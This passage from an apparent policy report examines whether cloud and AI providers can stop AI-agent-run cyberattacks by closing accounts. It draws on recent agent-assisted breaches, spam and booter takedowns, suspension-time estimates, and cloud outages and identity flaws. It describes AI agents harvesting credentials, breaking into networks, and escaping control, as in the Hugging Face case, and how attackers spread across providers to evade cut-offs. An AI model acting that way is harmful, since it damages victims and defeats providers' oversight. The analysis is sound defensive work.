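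Closing accounts is less effective against an attacker who uses several model providers. In a breach of nine Mexican government targets, a single operator used two AI platforms over about seven weeks, according to the wiki page *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach (Gambit Security, Feb 2026)*. If either platform had closed the account, the operator could have continued on the other. Each platform would also have seen only part of the work, which makes its purpose harder to recognise.

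In February 2026, Amazon reported a larger campaign, in which a Russian-speaking attacker using several commercial AI services broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February. Companies use these devices to control traffic between their own networks and the internet. The campaign averaged about 15 firewalls a day, which one person might struggle to manage without AI or other automation. But a person was directing it, so it is better evidence of what AI adds to a human attacker than of what agents can do alone.

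The victims in Amazon's case used the same product but not the same cloud provider, and Amazon saw no sign that the attacker had used AWS. Amazon could investigate the campaign but had no AWS account to close. This is the clearest example among these cases of an attack that the largest cloud provider could not have stopped by cutting off a customer. The AI services could have closed the attacker's accounts, but the attacker was using more than one service.

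### Attacks from inside a victim's cloud

In the fastest documented attack, which Google's investigators traced in 2026, a suspected criminal set up agents in one victim's cloud and harvested thousands of credentials in under six hours. If the victim's cloud provider had received an alert in the first minute and responded as fast as OpenAI did on 19 July, it would have first acted more than 90% of the way through those six hours. People working at that speed are too slow for an attack like this, so only an automatic limit or shutdown would have saved most of the credentials.

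The attacker's software for directing the agents ran in the first victim's cloud, but it may have sent its requests to a model running elsewhere. In that case, a model provider might have noticed the attack and closed the account. If the model also ran in the victim's cloud, as Google suspects happened in UNC6508's attacks, only the victim and its cloud provider could have stopped the inference.

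The first victim's addresses also gave the later attacks cover, and a large provider's addresses can do the same. In an agent-run attack that the security company Sysdig investigated in 2026, 12 requests to a victim's cloud account came from 11 different addresses, all belonging to a Cloudflare service that runs customers' code. Blocking one address would have stopped only one or two of the requests, and blocking all of Cloudflare would have cut off many legitimate services.

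The agent that Perplexity blocked in December 2026 was also looking for cloud credentials. A stolen cloud credential can give an attacker the victim's data and machines for the next attack, which can make that attack cheaper to run. Perplexity's defence did not protect the two other companies that lost credentials in related attacks, just as Hugging Face's cut-off did not protect OpenAI.

### Stolen access to AI services

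Someone who steals an account can also use the AI services it includes. CrowdStrike described a two-minute burst in May 2026 in which an intruder sent about 1,600 requests a second to AI models. No security team could have reviewed even a small sample of these requests before the burst ended. A limit on the account's use or spending could have stopped the intruder automatically, but it would have to be low enough to interrupt such a burst without blocking the owner's legitimate work.

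GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardest network in runs that cost $168 each. A fraudulent bill of $200,000, which is within the range Google reports, would cover about 1,200 such runs. The thief would have to steal an account with access to a model that capable and get around its safeguards. Thieves can also sell stolen access, so much of it probably goes to other uses. Still, a few hundred thousand dollars' worth of stolen inference is enough for a serious attack.

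A disputed bill gives the provider a reason to act, but a thief can collect several accounts in advance and move to the next when one closes. The agents that attacked Hugging Face found 14 working user credentials in a single public dataset, and later took dozens of keys to other companies' services from Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI was already supplying the agents' inference, so they didn't need to steal any. A criminal group with the same access might have used stolen keys to AI services to keep its agents running after losing its first account.

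### Which attacks become public

Providers report the attacks they can see, so these cases are not a random sample. Anthropic and OpenAI have records of their own models, and Google and Amazon have large teams that study attackers. Nobody has comparable records of an open-weight model running on an attacker's own chips. Suppose half of all agent attacks used a model provider and half used the attacker's own hardware, and investigators identified 90% of the first kind and 10% of the second. Then 90% of the published cases would involve a model provider, even though only half of all attacks did.

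Careless attackers are also more likely to be documented. Amazon learned much of what it knows about the FortiGate attack from files the attacker had left on a publicly accessible server. Gambit Security, which disclosed the Mexican breach, had recovered that attacker's materials. The Hugging Face attack is unusual because it was an accident, so the company running the agents had records of most of what they did and eventually helped the victim investigate.

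The published cases probably overstate how long providers usually take to cut off attackers, because a provider that closes a hostile account within minutes, before the attacker has reached anyone, has little reason to publish a detailed report. On the other hand, companies that sell AI models or security services benefit from reporting attacks they stopped, and they choose which attacks to describe. A few cases like these can show that a particular cut-off took 46 hours or ten days, but not how often cut-offs succeed.

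| Case | Where the model ran | Where the attack was staged | Who cut it off | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI's own systems | A Modal customer's container, a storage account and public websites | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 46 hours from the first command on a worker; OpenAI began stopping its agents 6 days later |
| About 30 organisations, 2025 | Anthropic's service | Unclear | Anthropic | About 10 days from noticing the activity |
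| FortiGate firewalls, early 2026 | Several commercial AI services | Servers outside AWS, as far as Amazon could see | Unclear | The campaign lasted at least 39 days |
| Mexican government, disclosed February 2026 | Two AI platforms | Unclear | Unclear | The campaign lasted about 7 weeks |
| Stolen cloud identity, May 2026 | AI services available to the stolen identity | Unclear | Unclear | The first burst lasted 2 minutes |
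| Credential harvest traced by Google, 2026 | Unclear | The first victim's cloud | Unclear | The harvest took under 6 hours |
| Perplexity and two other companies, December 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Perplexity, on its own systems only | Unclear |

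## What happened when providers cut attackers off

AI agents have run too few attacks to show whether cutting attackers off reduces the number of attacks. Spam and denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic until it stops responding, provide better evidence. Researchers have counted both for years, so they can compare the numbers before and after a provider or the police removed something that attackers depended on. In most of these cases, attackers had to rebuild without AI agents, so they would probably recover faster now.

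### McColo and the return of spam

On 11 November 2008, McColo, a hosting company in California, lost its internet connection. Its customers included the operators of six large botnets (groups of hijacked computers that take orders from a controller), which sent much of the world's spam. Complaints to McColo had achieved little. But Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric, the two networks that connected it to the internet, both cut it off after seeing the Washington Post's findings about its customers, as Clayton recounts in *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (2009).

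The hijacked computers stayed infected and online, but they stopped sending spam because they had lost their command and control. Spamhaus' *Another one bytes the dust* put the drop in attempted spam at about 60%. Other estimates ranged from 5% to 90%, and Spamhaus thought the low ones came from companies that counted only the spam getting past their blocklists, which already stopped most botnet spam. Clayton saw the drop at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. One of its filters, which rejected mail to addresses that didn't exist, had blocked as many as 900,000 messages on some days, but blocked about 50,000 a day after the disconnection.

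Four days later, McColo found a reseller that connected it to another network, Telia. Telia ended the connection within hours, but by then the infected computers had started sending spam again. An AI-run attack that depends on one model provider could stop and restart in the same way. Closing the account would stop the agents, but the attacker would still have the staging machines and any stolen credentials, and could resume with another account.

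After the McColo shutdown, one expert expected spam to recover in about a week, according to Schneier on Security's *Most Spam Came from a Single Web Hosting Firm*, but it took about 18 weeks. Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009) reported that the weekly average spam volume returned to its old level in the second half of March 2009, after growing by 1.2% a day that quarter. At that rate, spam would take 77 days to climb from 40% of its old level to 100%. *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown* (2009) also found that spam recovered fully, although 87% of the regions that sent it had seen some reduction.

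The spammers also became harder to cut off. Many of their control servers had moved to McColo from Atrivo, a host that shut down a month earlier, and some now moved to Russia. Google suspected that spammers were building sturdier botnets and running them below full capacity to avoid drawing attention to their new hosts. In *Latest Postini spam stats show the post-McColo calm is over*, Adam Swidler, who worked on Google's email security service, told BetaNews that botnets were moving away from central control, which left fewer bottlenecks to target.

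Later disconnections achieved less. After the host 3FN went offline in 2009, spam fell by about 30% but recovered within a month. Real Host, a large Latvian provider, lost its connection that August, and Google (2009) measured another 30% drop, which lasted two days. Security researchers then targeted the botnets themselves. They crippled Mega-D, which had infected more than 250,000 computers, and helped shut down or limit several others by early 2010. Even so, Google's *Q1'10 spam & virus trends from Postini* (2010) reported 6% more spam than a year earlier, because spammers could buy or rent another botnet.

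McColo's disconnection had such a large effect because many spammers depended on one host and few seem to have had a working spare. After that one big success for defenders, attackers spread out across more hosts. Anyone planning a large attack today can learn from this and arrange a second supplier in advance.

### Services that sell denial-of-service attacks

Websites called booters sell denial-of-service attacks, typically for $10 to $20 a month. Many customers are teenagers who want to knock an opponent out of an online game. Police have acted against booters repeatedly since 2016, and studies of those actions are the most careful measurements of what cutting attackers off achieves.

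*Booting the Booters*, by Collier, Thomas and colleagues, uses five years of attacks around the world, recorded by sensors that attackers mistake for machines they can exploit. The researchers modelled how many attacks to expect each week, given the long-term trend and the time of year, and looked for periods when the actual number was well below that. In December 2018, the FBI announced that it had arrested three booter operators and seized 15 domain names, which took seven services offline at once. The model's coefficient for this operation was −0.393, so the number of attacks was e^−0.393 = 67.5% of what it would otherwise have been. This drop of about 32% lasted ten weeks.

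There was no control group, so something else could have caused part of the drop. Differences between countries make this less likely. Attacks on targets in the United States fell by 49%, but attacks on targets in France hardly changed, possibly because French-speaking buyers have their own services.

*DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) examined the same operation using traffic at a large internet exchange and two internet providers. It found less traffic going to the machines that booters exploit, but no significant change in the traffic reaching victims or in the number of attacks. Collier and colleagues say that the study also found a reduction, but a smaller one than they did. They suggest that the difference may be because the study covered only October to January and so ignored seasonal effects. If attacks would otherwise have risen over the Christmas holidays, the raw numbers would understate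 the reduction.

In October 2016, HackForums, a popular hacking forum, closed its section for booters and banned their advertisements. Attacks fell by 30% for 13 weeks, even though the ban didn't remove any of the booters' machines. Taking down a single large booter, Webstresser, reduced attacks by 21% for three weeks. Meanwhile, attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled, which Collier and colleagues attribute to revenge against the Dutch police who had led the operation.

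Removing a payment method can also work. Collier and colleagues cite a study of vDOS, a large booter, in which only 11% of customers who had paid through PayPal switched to Bitcoin when they could no longer use PayPal. Losing one payment method would matter less to an organised group attacking with AI agents, because it probably knows several ways to pay.

The largest operation so far began on 14 December 2022, when the FBI seized 49 domain names belonging to 48 booters, about half of those then operating. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) compared four sets of attack records and found that attacks fell by 20 to 40% for at most about six weeks. The weekly number of attacks that one sensor network recorded dropped from about 45,000 to 25,000. The paper treats the measured effect as an upper limit because two of the four sets also showed a significant drop at Christmas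 2021, when there was no takedown.

Of the 48 booters, 23 never came back. The other 25 returned under new domain names, half of them within 19 hours, but attracted 80 to 90% fewer visitors than before. In May 2023, police seized 13 more domain names from 11 booters, most of which had already returned once. All 11 came back, half of them within 42 hours, and the total number of attacks didn't change measurably. The median time between registering a new name and having a working site also fell, from eight hours to two.

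The table compares these cut-offs by the amount of spam or attacks they prevented, measured in weeks of normal activity. For the booters, this is the average reduction multiplied by the number of weeks it lasted. For spam, which recovered gradually, the calculation assumes the average reduction was half the initial one.

| Action | Reduction | Duration | Weeks of normal activity prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
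| McColo, November 2008 | About 60% at first | About 18 weeks | About 5 |
| 3FN, 2009 | About 30% at first | Under a month | Under 0.7 |
| Real Host, August 2009 | About 30% at first | 2 days | Under 0.1 |
| HackForums section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 |
| Webstresser, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | 0.6 |
| 15 booter domains, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 |
| 49 booter domains, December 2022 | 20–40% | About 6 weeks | 1.2–2.4 |
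| 13 booter domains, May 2023 | None measurable | – | About 0 |

None of these actions prevented more than about five weeks of the attackers' normal activity. That can still be valuable, since five weeks of spam amounted to billions of messages. But a criminal planning a single large attack could wait until the disruption was over.

The seizures in December 2022 were possible because the booters relied on few suppliers. American companies had registered 43 of the 49 domain names, and one of them, Namecheap, had registered 40. By May 2023, the American share had fallen from 88% to 69% and Namecheap's from 82% to 54%. Some of this could be chance, because there were only 13 names in May, but it fits the pattern after McColo. The criminal market was also concentrated. Two booters accounted for more than half of the attacks booters reported, and they survived both rounds of seizures, so taking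 down half the services left much of the capacity in place.

In one respect, these results probably overstate how well cutting attackers off would work against AI-run attacks. Many of the seized booters never recovered their business, because a booter that changes its name loses customers who can't find it or are afraid to return. Attackers who run agents for themselves have no customers to lose. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* (2025) argues that it would be a success if booters lost their casual teenage users and kept only committed criminals, but those criminals are the ones most likely to organise a large attack with agents.

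### Funnull and the large clouds

Funnull, a content delivery network for criminals, served many fake investment, gambling and shopping sites. The security company Silent Push found in *Infrastructure Laundering* that Funnull had rented more than 1,200 IP addresses from Amazon and nearly 200 from Microsoft, apparently through stolen or fraudulent accounts. The two companies had taken back nearly all of these by the time the report came out, but Funnull kept acquiring new ones. Most lasted no more than a few weeks, and some lasted only days.

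Funnull could have relied on its hosts in Asia, which owned most of its addresses. But American addresses made its sites faster for American victims, and defenders find it hard to block a hyperscaler's addresses. These advantages partly explain why attackers use hyperscalers even though smaller hosts ask customers fewer questions.

Silent Push mainly criticizes Amazon and Microsoft for dealing with addresses one at a time. All the addresses were linked to a handful of domain names, so anyone who knew those names could list the whole network. Zach Edwards, a researcher at Silent Push, told KrebsOnSecurity (2025) he was surprised that Amazon could take down more than 1,200 addresses without connecting them to the same customer.

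Amazon replied that it already knew about the activity and had suspended every account it could link to Funnull. It said Funnull had obtained machines by fraud and never paid for them, so Amazon lost money and had good reason to stop the abuse. Amazon also complained that Silent Push had never reported the findings through Amazon's abuse channels, and that it had learned of them from a journalist. Microsoft said it enforces its rules when it detects violations. Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since Silent Push sells data for tracking such networks and Amazon is defending its reputation.

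Judging by Silent Push's own numbers, some addresses probably lasted much longer than a few weeks. In December 2024, about 170 of Funnull's 438 addresses (nearly 40%) belonged to Amazon and Microsoft. If each lasted three weeks, keeping 170 in use would take about eight new ones a day, and Funnull would have used up all 1,400 in under six months. But Silent Push had been tracking Funnull's use of Amazon for nearly two years, and its use of Microsoft went back to at least 2021. Either Funnull obtained most of the addresses late in that period, or a minority of long-lasting ones raised the average lifetime. Silent Push did find that Funnull had kept some of its Microsoft addresses for long periods.

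In May 2025, the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Funnull and its administrator, Liu Lizhi, which barred American companies from dealing with them. The Treasury said Funnull bought addresses in bulk from major cloud companies and sold them to criminals. According to Silent Push's *U.S. Treasury Sanctions FUNNULL CDN, FBI Issues Advisory Warning* (2025), American victims of scam sites linked to Funnull had reported more than $200 million in losses. Amazon's statement that Funnull never paid doesn't quite match the Treasury's account, but Funnull may have paid other cloud providers, or intermediaries who opened the accounts.

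Edwards told KrebsOnSecurity at the time that Funnull had used Amazon addresses every day since Amazon's January statement. Amazon said it had stopped hundreds of attempts by the group that year, more than one a day. Both could be true, because a provider that stops most attempts still hosts the attacker if a few succeed each week.

The sanctions didn't end the operation. Silent Push warned in *Numerous Western Companies May Still Need to Ban FUNNULL Admin Accounts* that some companies might not have closed the administrator's accounts. Silent Push (2026) later described new front companies and websites that block American visitors. The wider criminal network had expanded and now relied on hijacked accounts at AWS, Cloudflare, Google and Microsoft, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Triad Nexus Expands Global Fraud Operations Despite US Sanctions*. Know-your-customer checks wouldn't catch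 these accounts. The network had also turned to emerging markets, so American consumers may be safer while people in those markets face more fraud.

### RedVDS and its cloned machines

RedVDS rented out Windows machines to criminals from 2019 until Microsoft and police forces in several countries disrupted it in January 2026. In one month, more than 2,600 of these machines sent about a million phishing messages a day to Microsoft's customers. Each machine averaged only about 385 messages a day, which might not look strange to a hosting company. Machines rented for as little as $24 a month. At that price, 2,600 of them cost about $62,000 a month, or roughly $2 per thousand messages.

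RedVDS had no data centres. Microsoft traced its machines to at least five hosting companies in the United States, Canada, Britain, France and the Netherlands. Each company saw only part of RedVDS's business, and RedVDS kept no logs of what its customers did. Microsoft linked the service to about $40 million in reported fraud losses in the United States since March 2025.

The operator made the mistake of copying one Windows machine for every customer, so all the machines Microsoft identified had the same computer name. Legitimate providers give each machine a random name. Microsoft could see the shared name in attacks on many different organisations and connect them, although it wasn't hosting the attackers. This is good evidence that a very large company can recognise an attacker from patterns that no single victim would notice.

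Attackers with AI agents may leave fewer such patterns. RedVDS copied one machine because that was quick and cheap, but an agent could set up each machine differently at little extra cost. But agents running the same model with the same instructions may behave alike in ways their owner doesn't notice.

Public measurements of what happened after the takedown are hard to find. The hosting companies could take back their machines, but the customers could rent elsewhere. Some had also used RaccoonO365, a phishing service that an earlier operation had taken down, so they had already lost one supplier. The booter studies suggest that a service like RedVDS might return within days if its operator remained free, though with fewer customers. Researchers could test this by counting the phishing messages Microsoft's customers received each week before and after January 2026.

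### Capacity outside the large clouds

Being cut off by a hyperscaler matters less if attackers can move elsewhere, such as to a bulletproof host. Governments have started to target these hosts directly. In 2025, the United States sanctioned one of them, Aeza Group. On 20 July, Silent Push detected some of Aeza's IP addresses moving to a new network run by another company, Hypercore. Sanctions can stop American companies from doing business with a host, but its machines can keep running. Outsiders could see the move, so defenders who were watching could update their blocklists, but an old list would have let the traffic through.

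Some bulletproof hosts also depend on the large clouds. According to KrebsOnSecurity, the provider Stark Industries Solutions appeared at the start of Russia's invasion of Ukraine and became a relay for attacks and disinformation. Much of the hostile traffic that passed through it also went through American cloud providers. A large cloud provider could therefore interrupt some attacks that started elsewhere, but a host that loses one relay can look for another.

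Home devices are harder to cut off because no single company rents them out. Google acted against the residential proxy networks IPIDEA and NetNut in 2026. After the IPIDEA disruption, operators who lost devices began buying capacity from competitors. No public before-and-after measurements of proxy traffic are as good as those for booters, so it's unclear whether the actions reduced the total supply or only moved business between networks.

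Botnets of home devices can also attack directly. In October 2016, one built with Mirai software attacked Dyn, an internet infrastructure company, and caused outages at Twitter, PayPal, Reddit and Netflix. Collier and colleagues note that Mirai's author had released the code three weeks earlier, apparently out of fear of arrest, so anyone could build another. Attacks have since grown much larger. According to reports listed by Aviatrix, a cloud security company, US authorities have dismantled four botnets behind record attacks of 30 terabits a second. A million devices could produce that much traffic if each sent 30 megabits a second, which many home connections can support.

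Police also seized 53 more booter domain names in 2026 and emailed 75,000 people to ask them to stop attacking, according to Aviatrix's list. Earlier operations covered 15 domain names in 2018 and 49 in 2022. The increase partly reflects more police effort, but it also suggests that new services have kept replacing the old ones.

Home devices can replace only part of what the clouds supply for an attack by AI agents. A hijacked television can relay traffic or help flood a website, but it can't run a large model. An attacker cut off from every cloud could still easily find addresses, and probably staging machines, but would have more trouble replacing hundreds of specialised chips. Cutting off inference is therefore likely to have a longer-lasting effect than any seen in the booter or spam cases, provided the attacker has no chips in reserve.

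Criminals sometimes choose cloud servers over home devices. Richard Hummel of the network-monitoring company NETSCOUT told KrebsOnSecurity that noisy traffic, such as mass password guessing, used to come mostly from botnets but now passes mainly through large cloud providers. The pro-Russian group NoName057(16) has been good at replacing its cloud accounts as providers close them. Hummel thinks a quick takedown hardly matters in such cases, because an attacker can do the damage within an hour.

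### How quickly providers suspend attackers

Published measurements of the time between an abuse report and a suspension are hard to find. The closest figures for hyperscalers are the lifetimes of Funnull's addresses, which ranged from days to a few weeks, but these include any time before the abuse began and before anyone noticed it. Funnull may also have given up some addresses itself. The figures leave out accounts that Amazon closed before Funnull could use them, which makes Amazon look slower than it was.

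In known cases, providers took anywhere from hours to years to cut attackers off. Spamhaus had warned about McColo for several years before anyone disconnected it. When McColo reappeared, Telia disconnected it within hours. Telia's decision was much easier because newspapers had already described McColo's customers and two other companies had cut it off. The earlier delay seems to have come from the time providers needed to become sure enough to act.

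By comparison, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's simulated company in a median of 15.4 hours, and a real attacker using agents harvested thousands of credentials in under six hours. An address that lasted two weeks would give an agent time for about 21 consecutive 15.4-hour runs.

The table estimates how often a provider would suspend the machine before such an attack finished. It assumes that the attack begins as soon as the attacker gets the machine, and that the chance of suspension is the same in every hour. If half of hostile machines are suspended within *m* hours, the chance of a suspension within *t* hours is 1 − 2^(−*t*/*m*).

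| Median time to suspension | Chance of stopping a 6-hour attack | Chance of stopping a 15.4-hour attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 1% | 3% |
| 1 week | 2% | 6% |
| 1 day | 16% | 36% |
| 6 hours | 50% | 83% |
| 1 hour | 98% | Nearly 100% |

If providers cut their median response time from two weeks to one, they would still stop hardly any of these short attacks. They would need to respond within hours to make much difference. An attacker with spare machines could also carry on after losing one, so the true chances of stopping an attack are lower than those in the table.

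Providers could probably respond fastest to attackers they have already caught. If Amazon had checked new machines for a connection to Funnull's known domain names, as Silent Push suggests, it could have suspended those machines almost as soon as Funnull started using them. This wouldn't work against an attacker the provider had never seen, or one who changed domain names after each suspension.

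## Outages and breaches at shared providers

An outage at a cloud provider shows which organisations and services stop working at the same time when a shared system fails. It provides little evidence about whether an attacker could cause the same failure, or what data an intruder could take. Break-ins provide better evidence on both, but they are less common and providers publish less about them.

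### Three outages in the autumn of 2025

The longest of the three began in AWS's Northern Virginia region at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025 and lasted about 14 and a half hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to software that updates the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database service on which many other AWS services depend. One copy of this software was running unusually late and replaced a new list of addresses with an old one. A second copy then deleted the old list as out of date, which left DynamoDB with no addresses. The software couldn't repair this, so engineers had to fix it manually.

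AWS restored the addresses after 2 hours and 37 minutes, but the outage was only 18% over. The system that manages AWS's rented machines also uses DynamoDB, and it had lost its records of which servers were available. When DynamoDB came back, this system couldn't recheck all the servers fast enough and stopped making progress. AWS had no established procedure for this. Many customers couldn't start new machines until the next morning, although machines that were already running kept running.

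AWS divides its cloud into regions partly so that a failure in one doesn't spread to others, and this mostly worked. Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use them. But some customers elsewhere couldn't sign in to AWS's management website, and for about an hour and a half, users of the data service Redshift in every region couldn't use one of the ways to log in. Customers also couldn't open support cases for nearly three hours. The support system had moved to another region as planned, but a faulty account check locked legitimate users out.

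Nine days later, Azure Front Door, Microsoft's content delivery network, failed worldwide. The outage lasted from 15:45 UTC on 29 October until 00:05 the next day, according to *Azure AFD Outage* (2025) by Parametrix, an insurance firm that monitors cloud services. InfoQ (2025) reported that Microsoft 365, Xbox Live, Azure's management website and thousands of customers' sites depended on Front Door.

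Microsoft's explanation in *Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025) is that a sequence of changes to customers' settings produced data that Front Door's servers couldn't handle. Microsoft sends such changes out in stages and stops if the servers show problems, but this fault took effect only after a delay, so the changes passed every check. They reached servers around the world and overwrote the saved copy of the settings that Microsoft keeps for emergencies. Each crashed server then had to reload hundreds of thousands of configurations, which took about four and a half hours.

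The same safeguard had caught a similar fault earlier in October. Engineers bypassed it during a manual clean-up on 9 October, and this caused a smaller outage, mostly in Europe and Africa.

Cloudflare had an outage on 18 November 2025. According to its chief executive, a change to database permissions doubled the size of a file that helps Cloudflare recognise automated traffic (Prince, 2025, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*). The file then exceeded a size limit in the software that read it, and the software crashed. Most traffic failed for about three hours, and the last services recovered after nearly six. X and ChatGPT were among the sites affected (Belanger, 2025, *Widespread Cloudflare outage blamed on mysterious traffic spike*). Cloudflare's own login checks and access controls failed at the same time.

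| Outage | Duration | Reach | What failed together |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, 19–20 October 2025 | 14.5 hours | One region, plus some sign-ins elsewhere | Databases, new machines, traffic balancing, call centres, customer support |
| Azure Front Door, 29 October 2025 | 8.3 hours | Worldwide | Microsoft 365, Xbox Live, Azure's management website, customers' sites |
| Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 | About 3 hours, with full recovery after nearly 6 | Worldwide | Websites, login checks, access controls, Cloudflare's dashboard |

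Market share is a poor guide to how far each failure spread. AWS is the largest cloud provider, but its outage was mainly in one region. Cloudflare has far less cloud revenue, yet its failure was worldwide because one file went to every machine in its network. How far a failure spreads depends more on how many customers use the same running system and whether anything separates them.

Providers are trying to add such separation. Microsoft moved some of its own critical services to an isolated set of Front Door servers that ran on day-old settings, so a bad change would reach them a day late. This is a mild version of the diversity that critics of software monocultures recommended. Microsoft also planned to divide its customers into smaller groups by June 2026.

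These repairs didn't prevent every failure of this kind. On 30 September 2026, many postponed updates to Azure's network gateways resumed at about the same time and overloaded part of the control plane. Microsoft's *Azure status history* lists 33 affected regions and a duration of five hours and 45 minutes. According to Microsoft, customers could have done nothing to avoid the outage.

### What an attacker could learn from an accident

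None of these outages began with an attack. An outsider couldn't have caused them just by renting machines, but someone who had broken into a control plane might be able to cause similar ones. Checks for accidental errors wouldn't necessarily stop that person, who could choose a change that passes them, as the faulty change did on 29 October. The intruder might also interfere with the recovery.

Accidents can be hard to tell from attacks. Cloudflare's staff first suspected a huge denial-of-service attack, because the network recovered and failed again every few minutes and the status page, which another company hosted, happened to go down at the same time. The network fluctuated because only some versions of the file were bad, and staff took about three hours to find and fix the problem. If a provider instead mistook an attack for a fault, a three-hour delay would last half as long as the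 credential harvest that Google traced.

During an outage, customers may also lose the tools they would use against an intruder. A company that discovered on the night of 19 October that one of its AWS credentials had been stolen might have had trouble signing in to cancel it, while any machine the intruder was already using would have kept running. The outage would also have stopped an attacker from launching new machines in that region. An outage of several hours would therefore hurt an operation that constantly replaces its machines more than one that had acquired them in advance.

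Sending out changes quickly helps a provider block attackers, but it also spreads faulty changes quickly, unless the provider finds a way to test them in seconds. Cloudflare sends out its file every few minutes because attackers change their methods quickly, so the bad file also spread quickly. Front Door used to send customers' changes around the world in five to ten minutes. After the October outages, Microsoft blocked changes altogether for a week and then slowed them to about 45 minutes. These changes include firewall rules, so a customer under attack couldn't add a rule during that week, and afterwards had to wait much longer for a new one to take effect everywhere. Microsoft later aimed to cut the delay to about 15 minutes by the end of April 2026.

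### The chatbot failures of 3 September 2026

On 3 September 2026, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT failed within about an hour and a half of each other. AWS, Azure and Google Cloud reported no downtime that day, and Cloudflare denied having a problem, according to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*. Many people had assumed that a shared cloud or network provider was responsible.

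The companies' explanations differed. Anthropic reported errors from 13:23 UTC and later blamed an unspecified "infrastructure issue". Grok's developer, now called SpaceXAI, reported failures from 13:30 (CircleID, *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*) and traced them to its data centre in Memphis. OpenAI's problems began at 14:43. It blamed a routing error, which it fixed in 34 minutes, but ChatGPT had more errors later. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) found no public confirmation of a common cause.

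The first two failures started seven minutes apart, and a link between them is plausible. SpaceX apologised to "impacted compute partners" after the Memphis outage, and Anthropic had agreed in May to rent all the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis. SpaceXAI also listed its American interfaces as down and its European one as available, which fits a failure at one site. But SpaceX didn't name the partners in its apology, and Anthropic uses several other suppliers.

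Some people suggested that OpenAI's outage was a domino effect, in which users of Claude and Grok switched to ChatGPT and overloaded it. The outages could also have coincided by chance. Suppose each of the three companies has one three-hour incident a week, at a random time. The chance that a given incident at one company overlaps with incidents at both of the others is about (6/168)², or 0.13%, so the chance of a triple overlap within 52 weeks is about 7%. Less frequent incidents would make a triple overlap much rarer, but engineers in the same time zone tend to make changes at similar hours, which would make it more common.

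If the Memphis explanation is right for Claude, two of the leading models depended on a site owned by a company with about 3% of the cloud market. Someone looking only at the three hyperscalers would have missed this dependence. An attacker using Claude would have lost access along with everyone else, but could have switched to another model, as honest customers did.

Inference can also fail without a wider cloud outage. On 29 September 2026, a routine software update in one Swedish Azure region caused about 20 times the normal load on a system that looks up customers' account information. Microsoft's AI services there were unreliable for nearly six hours.

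### Intrusions through Microsoft's identity systems

In May and June 2023, a group linked to the Chinese government used a stolen signing key to read email that organisations kept in Microsoft's cloud. The key let the group pass as a legitimate user. It entered the mailboxes of more than 500 people at 22 organisations and took about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone, according to *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts.

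The group could have used the same key to open almost any mailbox in Microsoft's business email service. It probably didn't because it was spying on particular officials and wanted to stay hidden. Reading mail also takes time, but AI agents could remove that limit. An intruder with thousands of agents could search far more mailboxes at once, though far more customers would then have a chance to notice.

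In 2023, only one customer had to detect the intrusion. The State Department noticed unusual access in detailed logs that it paid extra for, and told Microsoft, which could then make the key useless against every customer, including those without such logs. The Board still concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft still couldn't explain how the group had obtained the key, which dated from 2016. The company had stopped replacing such keys by hand in 2021 after a replacement caused a major outage, and its fear of another outage had left it more exposed to a breach.

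In July 2025, the Dutch security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found a flaw that could have had an even wider reach. It was in Entra ID, the service Microsoft's business customers use to manage their users, and it could have given an attacker administrator rights at nearly every organisation that uses Entra. Mollema reported it on 14 July, and Microsoft fixed it worldwide within three days. Mollema described the flaw that September in *One Token to Rule Them All*. Microsoft found no sign that anyone had abused it, but customers couldn't easily check for themselves because attackers could have read data this way without leaving a record in the customers' own logs.

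The Entra flaw is strong evidence that a single flaw can put nearly all of a provider's customers at risk, although nobody is known to have lost anything through it and it should not be counted as a breach of millions of organisations. One skilled person found it while preparing for two conferences. AISI saw agents do original security research in its hardest range, and such agents could search for similar flaws on a much larger scale, for Microsoft or for an attacker.

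Two more flaws came to light in November 2026, and attackers had used both. The first was in Azure API Management, a service that sits in front of customers' software and stores the keys to it. Attackers could read those keys if a customer used an older version of the service and hadn't followed Microsoft's recommended security practices, according to ThreatRoundup's *Azure API Management Flaw Let Attackers Walk Off With Stored Secrets* (2026). Norway's security authority linked the flaw to attacks on the country's energy companies. Two of the companies, Skagerak Energi and Equinor, had disclosed that month that intruders were targeting their systems. *Azure Flaw Exploited to Target Secrets at Norwegian Energy Firms* (Kovacs, 2026) notes that other sectors were also affected. Microsoft hasn't said publicly how many customers lost keys.

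The second flaw was in Entra Connect Health, which monitors customers' identity systems. It exposed administrators' email addresses and basic details about their organisations, but did not let the attackers change anything. *Microsoft Confirms Entra Connect Health Flaw Exposed Admin Emails and Tenant Data* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Microsoft introduced the flaw on 23 July and discovered it 109 days later, on 9 November. The main danger now is phishing, according to *Microsoft admits hackers accessed customers' private data* (Okunytė, 2026). A list of administrators at many organisations would be particularly useful to an attacker whose agents can write a different message to each administrator.

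### The Air Force's Cloud One

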